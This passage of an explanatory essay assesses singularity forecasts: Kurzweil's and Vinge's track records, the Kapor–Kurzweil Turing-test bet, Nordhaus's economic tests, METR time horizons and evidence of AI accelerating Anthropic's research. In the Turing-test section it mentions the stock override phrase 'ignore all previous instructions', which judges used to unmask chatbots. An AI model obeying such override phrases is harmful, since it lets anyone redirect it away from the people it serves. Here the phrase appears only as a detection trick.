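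The physicist Theodore Modis, who specialises in growth curves, argued that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. The two are hard to tell apart at first. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Growth is 1% slower than on a true exponential at 1% of the ceiling and 10% slower at 10%, which someone with rough data could easily miss. A quantity that initially doubles every year goes from 10% of its ceiling to half in a little over three years. Its growth rate is then half what it was at the start, even though the data might have fitted an exponential very well a few years earlier.

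In 2002, Modis fitted an S-curve to a list of major turning points in the history of the universe, life and humanity. He concluded that the rate of change was near its peak and would soon begin to fall. Kurzweil used Modis's turning points, along with other people's lists, in his own chart and concluded that change was still accelerating. Both curves fitted the dates of past events reasonably well, so those dates could not show who was right, but their predictions for the next few decades differed.

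Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but replies that a new technology takes over when the old one reaches its limit. In his argument for *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), he gives the example of vacuum tubes. Engineers kept shrinking them until they could no longer maintain the vacuum, and then the industry turned to transistors. He expected flat chips to reach their limit within about fifteen years, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional chips to replace them.

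Computing has changed methods several times, which gives this reply some support. But the claim that another method will turn up is a "some day" claim. If computers stopped improving for ten years, Kurzweil could say that the next method was still on its way, and no further delay would prove him wrong. His figures, such as the yearly doubling of the computing speed that a given sum buys, are much easier to refute. If doubling took three years throughout a decade, that version of the law would be false, however promising the next method looked.

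The predicted date could also be wrong even if the law is true. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, someone who uses Moore's law to date the arrival of AI still has to judge how much computing power AI needs. If computers reach that level on schedule but AI does not arrive, that judgement was wrong, even though Moore's law held.

### "It would have happened if people had agreed"

Suppose nobody has merged with a machine by 2045. A forecaster who had predicted this can say the technology would have worked if society had agreed to it. That may be true, but it also spares her most of the embarrassment of being wrong, as some invented numbers show.

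Suppose she gives a 0.5 probability that engineers can make a working link between brains and AI by 2045, and a 0.4 probability that people will accept it if they can. Her forecast for the merger is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. Out of 100 such cases, the link would be infeasible in 50, feasible but unwanted in 30, and both feasible and accepted in 20. There is no merger in 80 of these cases, and the link is infeasible in 50 of those 80. So if no merger happens, the probability that the link was infeasible rises only from 0.5 to 50 ÷ 80, or 0.625.

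The table shows how this changes with the chance of acceptance, keeping the chance of feasibility at 0.5.

| Chance of acceptance if feasible | Chance of the merger | Chance that the link was infeasible, if there is no merger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

The less likely people are to accept the technology, the less a failure counts against its feasibility. But a forecaster who was confident about the merger can't use this defense. If she gave the merger a 90% chance, she must have thought people were at least 90% likely to accept a working link. If she then blames the public for refusing, she has to admit that she was badly wrong about the public.

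Chalmers's argument has a similar clause. He predicts superintelligence "absent defeaters", and a decision not to go ahead is one of the defeaters. He is honest in stating this condition at the start, but he leaves the list of defeaters open. If there were no superintelligence in 2300, his defenders could probably find something that had prevented it. Armstrong and colleagues observe that a model gives no information about futures in which its assumptions turn out to be wrong, so a forecaster predicts less with each condition she adds.

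The remedy is to make two forecasts and fix their conditions in advance. The feasibility forecast might be that by 2045 at least one team will have shown that volunteers can use a brain link to do a specified task, provided that at least one country permits the trials. Suppose a country does permit them, and that a team has a 90% chance of demonstrating the link by then if it is feasible. If nobody does, the probability that the link is infeasible rises from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 0.91. This is much more informative than 0.625, because public reluctance can no longer explain the failure.

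The forecast about acceptance would be conditional. For example, if the link is legal and costs less than a month's average wages by 2040, a quarter of people in advanced countries will have one by 2045. If the price stays higher, the forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted. If the price falls and people still don't want the link, the forecaster can't add afterwards that better government advertising would have changed their minds.

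MacAskill and Moll's bet does not separately test whether AI is capable enough and whether companies use it. Growth of 15% would need both, so if Moll wins, the result won't show which was missing.

### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

Kurzweil has put one of his predictions in a form that does not depend on acceptance. In 2002, he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kapor's side of the bet reads: "By 2029 no computer - or "machine intelligence" - will have passed the Turing Test." The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. It was the first bet on Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation, and according to *The Million Dollar Long Bet* it was the largest there until the investor Warren Buffett bet on index funds.

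Alan Turing left out many details when he described his test in 1950, including how long the judge should have. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, supplies them in rules he wrote in consultation with Kapor. Three judges each spend two hours conversing by text with each of four candidates, a computer and three people. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

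To prevent disputes, the rules require that the humans in the test have no neural implants or genetic enhancements, since Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines. The computer may simulate biological neurons but may not contain any. A three-member committee chooses the judges and settles the remaining details. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their nominees, fill two of the places and jointly choose the third member.

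A test session consists of at least three trials, each with its own interviews and votes, but the rules do not set the number of trials the computer has to pass. If the judges could not tell the computer from the people and ranked everyone at random, the computer could still fail the ranking in up to half of the trials through bad luck. The committee would have to settle that number before the test and also decide how expert the judges should be.

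Despite these gaps, the rules have already been useful. In 2014, organisers of an event in London announced that a chatbot posing as a Ukrainian boy had passed the Turing test by fooling a third of its judges in five-minute chats. People wrote to congratulate Kurzweil on winning his bet, but he declined the victory, which he might have been tempted to accept without agreed rules.

Long Bets lists no winner yet. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, where Barnett (2020) posted a question about the bet, have given Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

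### Five minutes or two hours

Headlines about machines passing the Turing test have become more credible since 2014. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the San Diego experiments with GPT-4.5. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds an experiment with longer conversations. The tests differ from the bet in several ways.

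| | The bet | Short experiments | Longer experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 hours with each candidate | 5 minutes with both at once | 15 minutes with both at once |
| Human rivals | Three | One | One |
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee | Students and paid online volunteers | Paid online volunteers |
| To pass | Fool two of three judges and do well enough in the ranking | Judges do no better than chance | Judges do no better than chance |

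The experiments involved 284 participants and 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game. The result depended heavily on the model's instructions. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when Jones and Bergen told it to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, but 36% of the time when they told it only to convince the judge that it was human. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which suggests that it is hard to tell people from machines in five minutes.

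Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that even in the fifteen-minute games, judges picked OpenAI's newer GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, and ELIZA 17%. This gives Kurzweil's prediction moderate support, although a two-hour test is eight times as long and gives a machine many more chances to contradict itself.

The committee could also choose better judges. In the short experiments, most people made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. The judges who were most often right typed something bizarre or tried a known trick, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen are not sure whether these methods helped the judges or whether better judges happened to use them. Judges who had read the paper would presumably try them anyway.

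Questions about human experience were among the least effective in the short experiments. This is awkward for Kapor, who argued that a computer without a body or feelings could not fool a smart judge who asked such questions, because people don't write most of that knowledge down and a machine cannot learn it from books. Jones and Bergen suggest that the questions were ineffective because the models' training data contains so much writing about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

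Kurzweil bet Kapor that a machine would pass, but he also claimed that no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test without fully human intelligence. The models in San Diego did well partly by making mistakes and using slang. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". If a machine gets through two hours of questions in the same way, Kurzweil will win the bet but may still be wrong about what it takes to pass.

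## How accurate have dated singularity forecasts been?

The bet runs until the end of 2029 and Kurzweil's singularity is not due until 2045, but the dates of many of his other predictions have passed. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted what life would be like in 2009 and 2019. He based those predictions on the same law of accelerating returns that he uses to date the singularity, so their accuracy gives some idea of how far to trust that law. Estimates of his accuracy range from 94% to about 3%, partly because graders have interpreted his words very differently.

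### Kurzweil's own count

Early in 2010, Michael Anissimov wrote that seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to pick out seven when he had made 108. By his count, 89 had fully come true by the end of 2009. He called 13 more "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years. Three were partially correct, two were about ten years early, and one, which he called tongue in cheek, was wrong. The first two groups together make up 94% of the 108 predictions, and the 89 alone make up 82%.

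The science journalist John Rennie examined Kurzweil's defence of the seven in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and he maintained that many if not most new chips were three-dimensional. Rennie answered that they were a niche product, citing a 2008 market survey that projected they would make up about 25% of the memory market and only about 6% of the rest of the chip market by 2015.

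Two other disputes were about whether a predicted product had to be widely used or only had to exist. Kurzweil had predicted displays built into eyeglasses. Some existed, and he pointed out that he had never claimed they would be common. That defence is reasonable if he predicted only that they would be feasible. He had also predicted that people would commonly use translation software to talk by phone across languages. He defended this by citing smartphone apps released at the end of 2009, though he allowed that one could quibble about how common their use was. Showing that the apps existed is not enough here, because he had predicted that their use would be common.

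The word "computer" also made forecasts hard to judge. Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. Rennie was willing to count music players and credit cards with chips, but he still doubted that many people carried a dozen, or that the devices were networked. Kurzweil also said in a 2005 talk that computers would disappear by 2010. If smartphones fulfill that prediction, it had already come true when he made it, since BlackBerry and Treo phones had been on sale for three years.

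### What the volunteers found

Stuart Armstrong, who studied the dates of AI predictions with Sotala, wanted independent people to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, he split them into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on a Reddit forum about the future. Nine volunteers graded statements in random order, from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". A second group graded the predictions through Youtopia, a volunteering website.

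In 2020, Armstrong did the same with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 judgements, and 24 of them graded every statement. The table shows the share of judgements in each group.

| | 2009, Armstrong's volunteers | 2009, Youtopia | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 42% | 30% | 24% |
| Cannot decide | 12% | 13% | 10% |
| False or weakly false | 46% | 57% | 67% |

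More than half of the judgements of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were "false". Slashdot reported 52%, with another 15% "weakly false", but its five shares add up to 101%. A reader of Armstrong's results reported 50% "false", and his shares add up to 99%, so the true figure is probably about 51%. The same reader had seen the results for 2009 and guessed in advance that 35% to 45% of the new judgements would be "false", which was too low.

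We would expect predictions to be less accurate twenty years ahead than ten. But in 2005 Kurzweil predicted the singularity for 2045, forty years ahead, so this decline in accuracy is not encouraging.

His mistakes may also follow a pattern. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought he overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but predicted software much better. Speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had arrived, although mostly late, while chips were still made of silicon instead of the carbon nanotubes he expected. This is one reader's impression, not a count, but if it is right, it gives us more reason to trust his forecast of human-level AI, which is mostly software, than his forecast of nanobots in the brain.

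### Problems with the grading

Kurzweil counted 108 predictions where Armstrong counted 172, and how a grader splits them affects the score. For example, Kurzweil predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, but that most local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one out of two because most roads hadn't changed, even though his prediction about intelligent roads had failed.

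Splitting predictions into separate statements can also lower Kurzweil's score. All the graders agreed on only five of the statements about 2019, which they marked false. All five concern virtual reality, including the transmission of touch. These statements are linked, since hardly anyone would prefer virtual company if the illusion wasn't convincing, so a single mistake about the technology counted against Kurzweil five times.

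Graders also have to decide what counts as a prediction. In the main text of the 1999 book, Kurzweil suggested only that drugs cutting off a tumour's blood supply would help reduce cancer. But in an imaginary conversation, a woman from the future tells him that treatments like these have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. He answers that he hadn't been willing to predict that. Rennie complained that this was having it both ways.

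The volunteers knew whose predictions they were grading, and many came from a forum whose members often have strong views about Kurzweil. A commenter on *Kurzweil's predictions*, another LessWrong discussion, suggested using raters who did not know who had made the predictions, and giving some of them the opposite of each prediction. If 60% of one group agreed that a technology is ubiquitous and 55% of another group agreed that it is not, the figures would add up to 115%, so some raters would have to be agreeing with whatever they read.

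The most serious problem is that nobody knows what score an ordinary forecaster would have got. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong told graders to ignore how trivial a statement was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would count as true. A forecaster could therefore raise his score by adding obvious statements. The prediction with the best grade for 2019 was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Armstrong defends it on the grounds that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, but making it did not require a theory of accelerating technology.

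Armstrong strongly suspects that most people's predictions in 1999 would have been much worse than Kurzweil's. To find out, we would need to know which of Kurzweil's statements other people believed at the time. One commenter remembered reading Kurzweil's book in high school and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. Notes like these from a few hundred readers would be the right kind of evidence.

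### A much lower estimate

In 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu graded a different list of Kurzweil's predictions, from Wikipedia. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited that list when claiming that 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions (86%) were correct or nearly so. Luu read the predictions strictly, as Kurzweil had worded them, and found that 4 of the 59 he could grade were correct (7%). Counting as correct three more that he had left out as doubtful would raise this to 7 of 62 (11%). The list included older predictions, such as a voice-activated typewriter by 1985, so Luu's 7% is not directly comparable with the volunteers' results.

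The correct predictions also tended to be safe ones, such as the prediction that no economic collapse would stop growth. Luu thinks the bold ones failed because Kurzweil expected exponential growth almost everywhere and rounded figures up to fit. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that human lifespans were increasing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years they would be increasing by more than a year every year. According to Luu, the real rate was about 0.3 years per year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

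Bold predictions tend to score poorly by Luu's standard. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the British futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil did about as well as other futurists. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50%, but he had made only nine predictions, mostly about the next five to ten years in his own field. The economist Bryan Caplan reports that he has won all 23 of his bets, mostly against people who expected something dramatic. His record shows good judgement about which bets to take, but someone using his method would never have predicted the internet.

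Luu was partly responding to Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Earlier in 2022, Karnofsky had argued in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* that past futurists did reasonably well. Using Armstrong's results, he rated Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", judging the predictions too aggressive overall but with some notable hits. He also saw some reason to take today's long-range forecasters seriously, because they put more effort into evidence and probabilities than earlier futurists did.

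Luu answers that a probability is only as good as the understanding behind it. He also objects that Karnofsky counted "weakly true" as a success and misread Armstrong's percentages. The 12% graded "true" is a share of all the graders' votes, not of the predictions, and graders could skip statements. Luu looked at the average grade for each statement and found that only 3 of the 105 were closest to "true", while 32 were closest to "false".

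Luu is right that votes and predictions are different, but his rule is strict. A statement that 25 graders mark true and five mark false averages 1.67, which rounds to "weakly true". Other rules give higher counts: "true" was the median grade for 6 statements and the most common grade for 14. These counts stay the same without the graders who skipped many statements, so the skipping seems to have had little effect. Under the three rules, between 3% and 13% of the statements count as true. Including "weakly true" statements raises Kurzweil's score, but it stays far below 94%.

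### A comparison with 1967

Kurzweil's forecasts can be compared with those in *The Year 2000*, a famous 1967 book in which the American strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright had eight experts grade these forecasts in 2002. The experts used a five-point scale, on which 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true and 2 meant a good one that had come true. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the forecasts met that standard.

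The experts gave some of their best grades to widespread business use of computers and to satellites that broadcast directly to homes. They gave some of their worst to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Only 8 of Kurzweil's 105 statements about 2019, or about 8%, had an average grade below 2. Kahn and Wiener therefore did much better over 33 years than Kurzweil did over 20. Albright's rule was, if anything, stricter than Armstrong's, because an expert who thought a forecast had come true could still give it a 2, while Armstrong's graders could give any true statement a 1.

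But many of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were broad, such as "multiple applications" for lasers, and so were harder to get wrong than Kurzweil's descriptions of daily life. We also don't know what other experts in 1967 would have predicted, so even the 45% figure is hard to interpret.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many of the innovations to arrive. If so, they were hugely overconfident, and Kurzweil isn't the only futurist whose confidence exceeded his accuracy. But they overestimated their accuracy in advance, whereas Kurzweil gave himself 94% after the date had passed.

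### Possible, or in common use?

If acceptance is the main obstacle, Kurzweil's predictions that something would be possible should have been more accurate than his predictions that many people would use it. Armstrong's *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores* gives the average grade for every statement about 2019. The table sorts nine of these statements, in shortened form, only as an illustration. They are not a fair sample, because the graders found most of them especially true or especially false.

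| Statement about 2019 | What it claims | Average grade (1 true, 5 false) |
|---|---|---|
| A projected image can fool people into thinking someone is present | Possible | 5.0 |
| A fully convincing virtual sense of touch is widely available | Both | 5.0 |
| Cochlear implants are very effective and widely used | Both | About 2.5 |
| Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images | In common use | 5.0 |
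| Virtual touch is popular for medical examinations and sex | In common use | 5.0 |
| People often prefer virtual touch even when their partner is nearby | In common use | 5.0 |
| Computers are largely invisible and embedded everywhere | In common use | 4.4 |
| People use strong encryption, but privacy is still a political issue | In common use | 1.4 |
| The human underclass is still an issue | Neither | 1.3 |

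The five statements about common use average about 4.2, slightly better than the one statement about possibility. If the objection were right, we would expect the opposite, but one statement is far too few to support a comparison.

The prediction that people in 2019 would prefer a virtual sense of touch to the real thing failed because nobody could make a convincing one. Predictions like this about use failed because the technology did not work, so they don't show whether people would have accepted it. Encryption, on the other hand, spread partly because browsers and messaging apps switched it on for everyone, including people who had never thought about it.

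Graders disagreed about the prediction on cochlear implants, probably because "widely used" is vague and they interpreted it differently. More of them chose "true" than any other grade, but many chose "false" or "weakly false". Luu, who is usually much stricter, counts a similar prediction as correct. Of the 30 people who graded the statement about invisible computers, 27 called it false or weakly false, but one reader thought this was unfair because much of the computing he relied on took place out of sight, in computers around the world.

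### Lessons and meetings in 2020

Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would happen remotely. Both predictions were false in 2019 but came true in many countries in the spring of 2020, because governments closed schools and offices to slow the spread of COVID-19. Armstrong had told his graders to ignore the pandemic, so Kurzweil got no credit for this.

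The technology had hardly changed in those few months. Free video calls had been available since the mid-2000s, and people could have held most of their meetings online for years, but they didn't want to. Kling (2017) wrote in *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations* that most teachers and students were still not comfortable with distance learning. He added that telemedicine, which Kurzweil had expected to be in wide use by 2009, was only starting to reach the health care system.

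This is the clearest case in Kurzweil's record of adoption lagging behind capability, and it supports the reviewers who complain that he neglects human factors. He would have been right to forecast that remote lessons would be feasible by 2019, but whether they became normal depended on what teachers, parents and employers wanted, and later on the COVID-19 pandemic. Even in 2020, at least a third of the world's schoolchildren could not get remote lessons when their schools closed, according to an estimate by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency.

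The reversal also weakens a common defence of Kurzweil, that he gets the facts right but the dates wrong. In 2019, some readers thought that most of his predictions for 2009 had come true by then. If he is always ten years early, his predictions for 2019 should mostly be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should mostly be true by 2039. By the same reasoning, the singularity he predicted in 2005 for 2045 would come in 2055 or 2085.

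Armstrong expects Kurzweil's score to rise over time, because many of the predictions, once true, should stay true. That is reasonable for predictions about what engineers can make, since that knowledge is rarely lost. But people can stop using a technology. The prediction about remote teaching was false in 2019, true in 2020, and false again within a few years, after schools reopened and most pupils returned to their classrooms. Its grade therefore depends heavily on the date of the assessment.

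### Vinge's dates

Vinge made far fewer predictions than Kurzweil, and only one of them has dates. In 1993, he predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. No machine was more intelligent than people in all areas by then, so the prediction failed in that form, but it is fairer to judge him by his more careful range of 2005 to 2030.

Vinge was right that the event would not happen before 2005. This was a modest success, since most sceptics would have agreed with him, though Good had thought it would probably come sooner. The other half of Vinge's forecast is still open, as his range has a little over four years left as of October 2026.

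The years that have passed without the event are already some evidence against Vinge's forecast. He gave no probabilities, but suppose he meant a 90% chance between 2005 and 2030, spread evenly over those 26 years, with a 5% chance before and a 5% chance after. He would then have given about a 19% chance of reaching the end of 2026 without the event. A sceptic who gave the whole period a 10% chance, spread the same way, would have given about 92%. If the event doesn't happen by the end of this year, the sceptic will have given the actual outcome almost five times the probability that Vinge did. The ratio would be smaller if Vinge thought the later years more likely, and the calculation leaves out the abilities AI systems have gained since 1993.

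Someone who accepted Vinge's forecast in 1993 should still accept it now, even if the singularity never comes. With the same invented numbers, about 73% of the probability remaining at the end of 2026 falls in the next four years.

One of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence was a person closely coupled to a computer. His defenders might count a scientist working with a chatbot, but that would also be too generous, because Vinge thought in 1993 that a PhD with a good workstation already made a formidable team. If that sort of partnership were enough, the event would have happened before 2005, which is earlier than his forecast allowed.

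## What can be tested before the predicted date?

Vinge's predicted range ends in 2030 and Kurzweil predicts a singularity in 2045, but people can learn something about both forecasts sooner, because a theory about 2045 usually has consequences for next year too. It is hard to find consequences that critics of the theory don't also expect. If believers and sceptics both expect computers to get cheaper, a fall in prices doesn't support either side.

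### Turning a distant forecast into near ones

In this method, two people who disagree work out what each view implies for the next year or two and pick events to which they would give different odds. They write resolution criteria in advance, which are the rules for judging whether each event happened. Each person states a probability for every event, and they score the probabilities when the dates have passed.

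Companies rarely say what people should see before the predicted date if their own forecasts are on course. Anthropic, for example, didn't do so when it predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines the prediction precisely enough for events to refute it, describes what would have to happen before 2027 if it were on course, and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true.

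Resolution criteria can make a bold forecast easy to judge. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this mostly false, but notes that it is hard to judge because AI is much better at some things than others. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he does, so the review could simply mark his forecast false.

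Forecasters often score predictions with the Brier score. Suppose Ann and Bob forecast four milestones. Bob knows nothing about them and gives each one a probability of 0.5.

| Milestone | Ann's probability | Did it happen? | Ann's squared gap | Bob's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.7 | No | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.6 | No | 0.36 | 0.25 |
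| Average | | | 0.225 | 0.25 |

Ann wins with the lower score, but this is weak evidence that she understands the subject. If milestone B had failed too, her score would have been 0.375 and she would have lost badly. Even if all four milestones were coin tosses, she would have had a 5 in 16 chance of beating Bob. Under Ann's probabilities, the actual outcomes had a chance of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 0.086, compared with 0.0625 under Bob's. The ratio is about 1.4, so someone who began undecided between them should now be 58% confident in Ann's probabilities. The evidence is even weaker if all four milestones depend on the same thing, such as whether one company releases a new model on time.

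### Signs in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the American economist William Nordhaus used a theory of the singularity to derive early signs that would appear in national statistics if progress in computing were about to make the whole economy grow explosively.

Production needs labour, energy and materials as well as computing, so the effect of cheaper computing on growth depends on how easily firms can substitute it for these other inputs. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If firms increase their use of computing relative to labour by more than 1%, the elasticity is above 1 and computing takes a growing share of their spending. If they increase it by less than 1%, the elasticity is below 1 and the share shrinks. As computing becomes almost free, its share then falls close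 to zero, and the supply of labour determines how fast the economy grows.

If the elasticity is above 1, computing's share of production approaches 100%. The economy invests part of its output in more and better computers, which produce more output to invest. In Nordhaus's model the growth rate approaches h + ce^(ht), where h is the yearly improvement in computing, t is time in years and c depends on how much people save. If h is 10%, the second term doubles about every seven years. The growth rate therefore rises exponentially, even though computing improves at a constant rate. Nordhaus ran a simulation with constant labour, 10% yearly improvement and an elasticity of 1.25, and growth became extremely fast after about seventy years. Workers' share of output became tiny, but output was so large that their wages soared.

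He then checked six signs against American data.

| Variable | Sign of a singularity | What Nordhaus found | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Too close to 1 to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Peaked in the 1950s; about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rising | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
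| Capital compared with output | Rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Rising, though the share of computers fell recently | Positive |
| Productivity outside the information industries, in case statisticians miss gains inside them | Rising | No broad rise up to 2014 | Negative |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as the moment when economic growth passes 20% a year. He extended the two positive trends and estimated that it was about a century or more away. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that the data reject four of the six predictions. This slightly overstates the result, because Nordhaus calls one of the four ambiguous.

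Nordhaus also looked at what people buy, using figures for 89 kinds of consumption since 1929. If spending moved towards the goods whose prices fall fastest, the whole economy would grow more like its fastest industries. Spending moved slightly away from those goods instead, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year.

The signs are more convincing than the dates predicted from them. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. He extended the recent rise in that share in a straight line and estimated that it would reach 80% in 2100, give or take twenty years. If his model is right, the share should rise faster as growth speeds up, so his date could be much too late.

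His data also end between 2012 and 2015, long before ChatGPT. In the 2021 journal version, he still put the singularity after 2100, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. American statistical agencies publish most of these series regularly, so an economist could easily repeat the tests.

These statistics are a fair test of forecasts of explosive economic growth, but not necessarily of forecasts about AI, because a laboratory could start Good's intelligence explosion without at first changing any of them. The effects might appear early in the figures for chip makers and data centres, but not in those for hospitals and factories.

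### How long a task can an AI finish?

Tests of AI systems provide more evidence about Good's version. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to skilled people and to AI systems. It measures a task's length by how long the people take, and defines a system's time horizon as the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, puts the horizon at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. Across successive systems, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

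If AI is about to stall, the doubling should slow down, so the trend is a useful test. But METR is reaching the limit of what it can measure. In spring 2026, it found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to add because someone has to time experts on them for days or weeks.

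Nobody knows what horizon would count as automation, either. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call this a huge weakness of their earlier forecasts, which used METR's trend to predict when AI would take over coding. They cannot say how long the horizon would have to be, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The answer also depends on the kind of task. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks whose results are easy to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work. By these estimates, a system with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks would have a horizon of 240 hours, or six working weeks, on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on the internal ones.

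The technology writer Ramez Naam gives that shortfall more weight in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their own staff use AI. He reports that the length of internal tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest, and that the gap is widening. The Redwood researcher doubts that the gap is growing quickly. Further releases of the same data could settle this within a year, and the result would matter to anyone who uses METR's trend to predict when an intelligence explosion will happen.

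### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Good's loop requires AI to make AI research faster. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Sarma and colleagues suggest using a figure of this kind as a trigger, so that planners who expect AGI to take a long time reconsider if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

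In August, Anthropic had also said publicly that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. This is compatible with the 26%. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% of the old time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. AI also helps with the rest of the work, so the real speed-up could be larger.

METR then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up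 its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

This is the best outside evidence so far that the first turn of Good's loop has begun, but the figure is very uncertain. The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later pace look faster than it was (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Employees said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this little weight,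 partly because individual employees can get faster without the whole company speeding up as much.

Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

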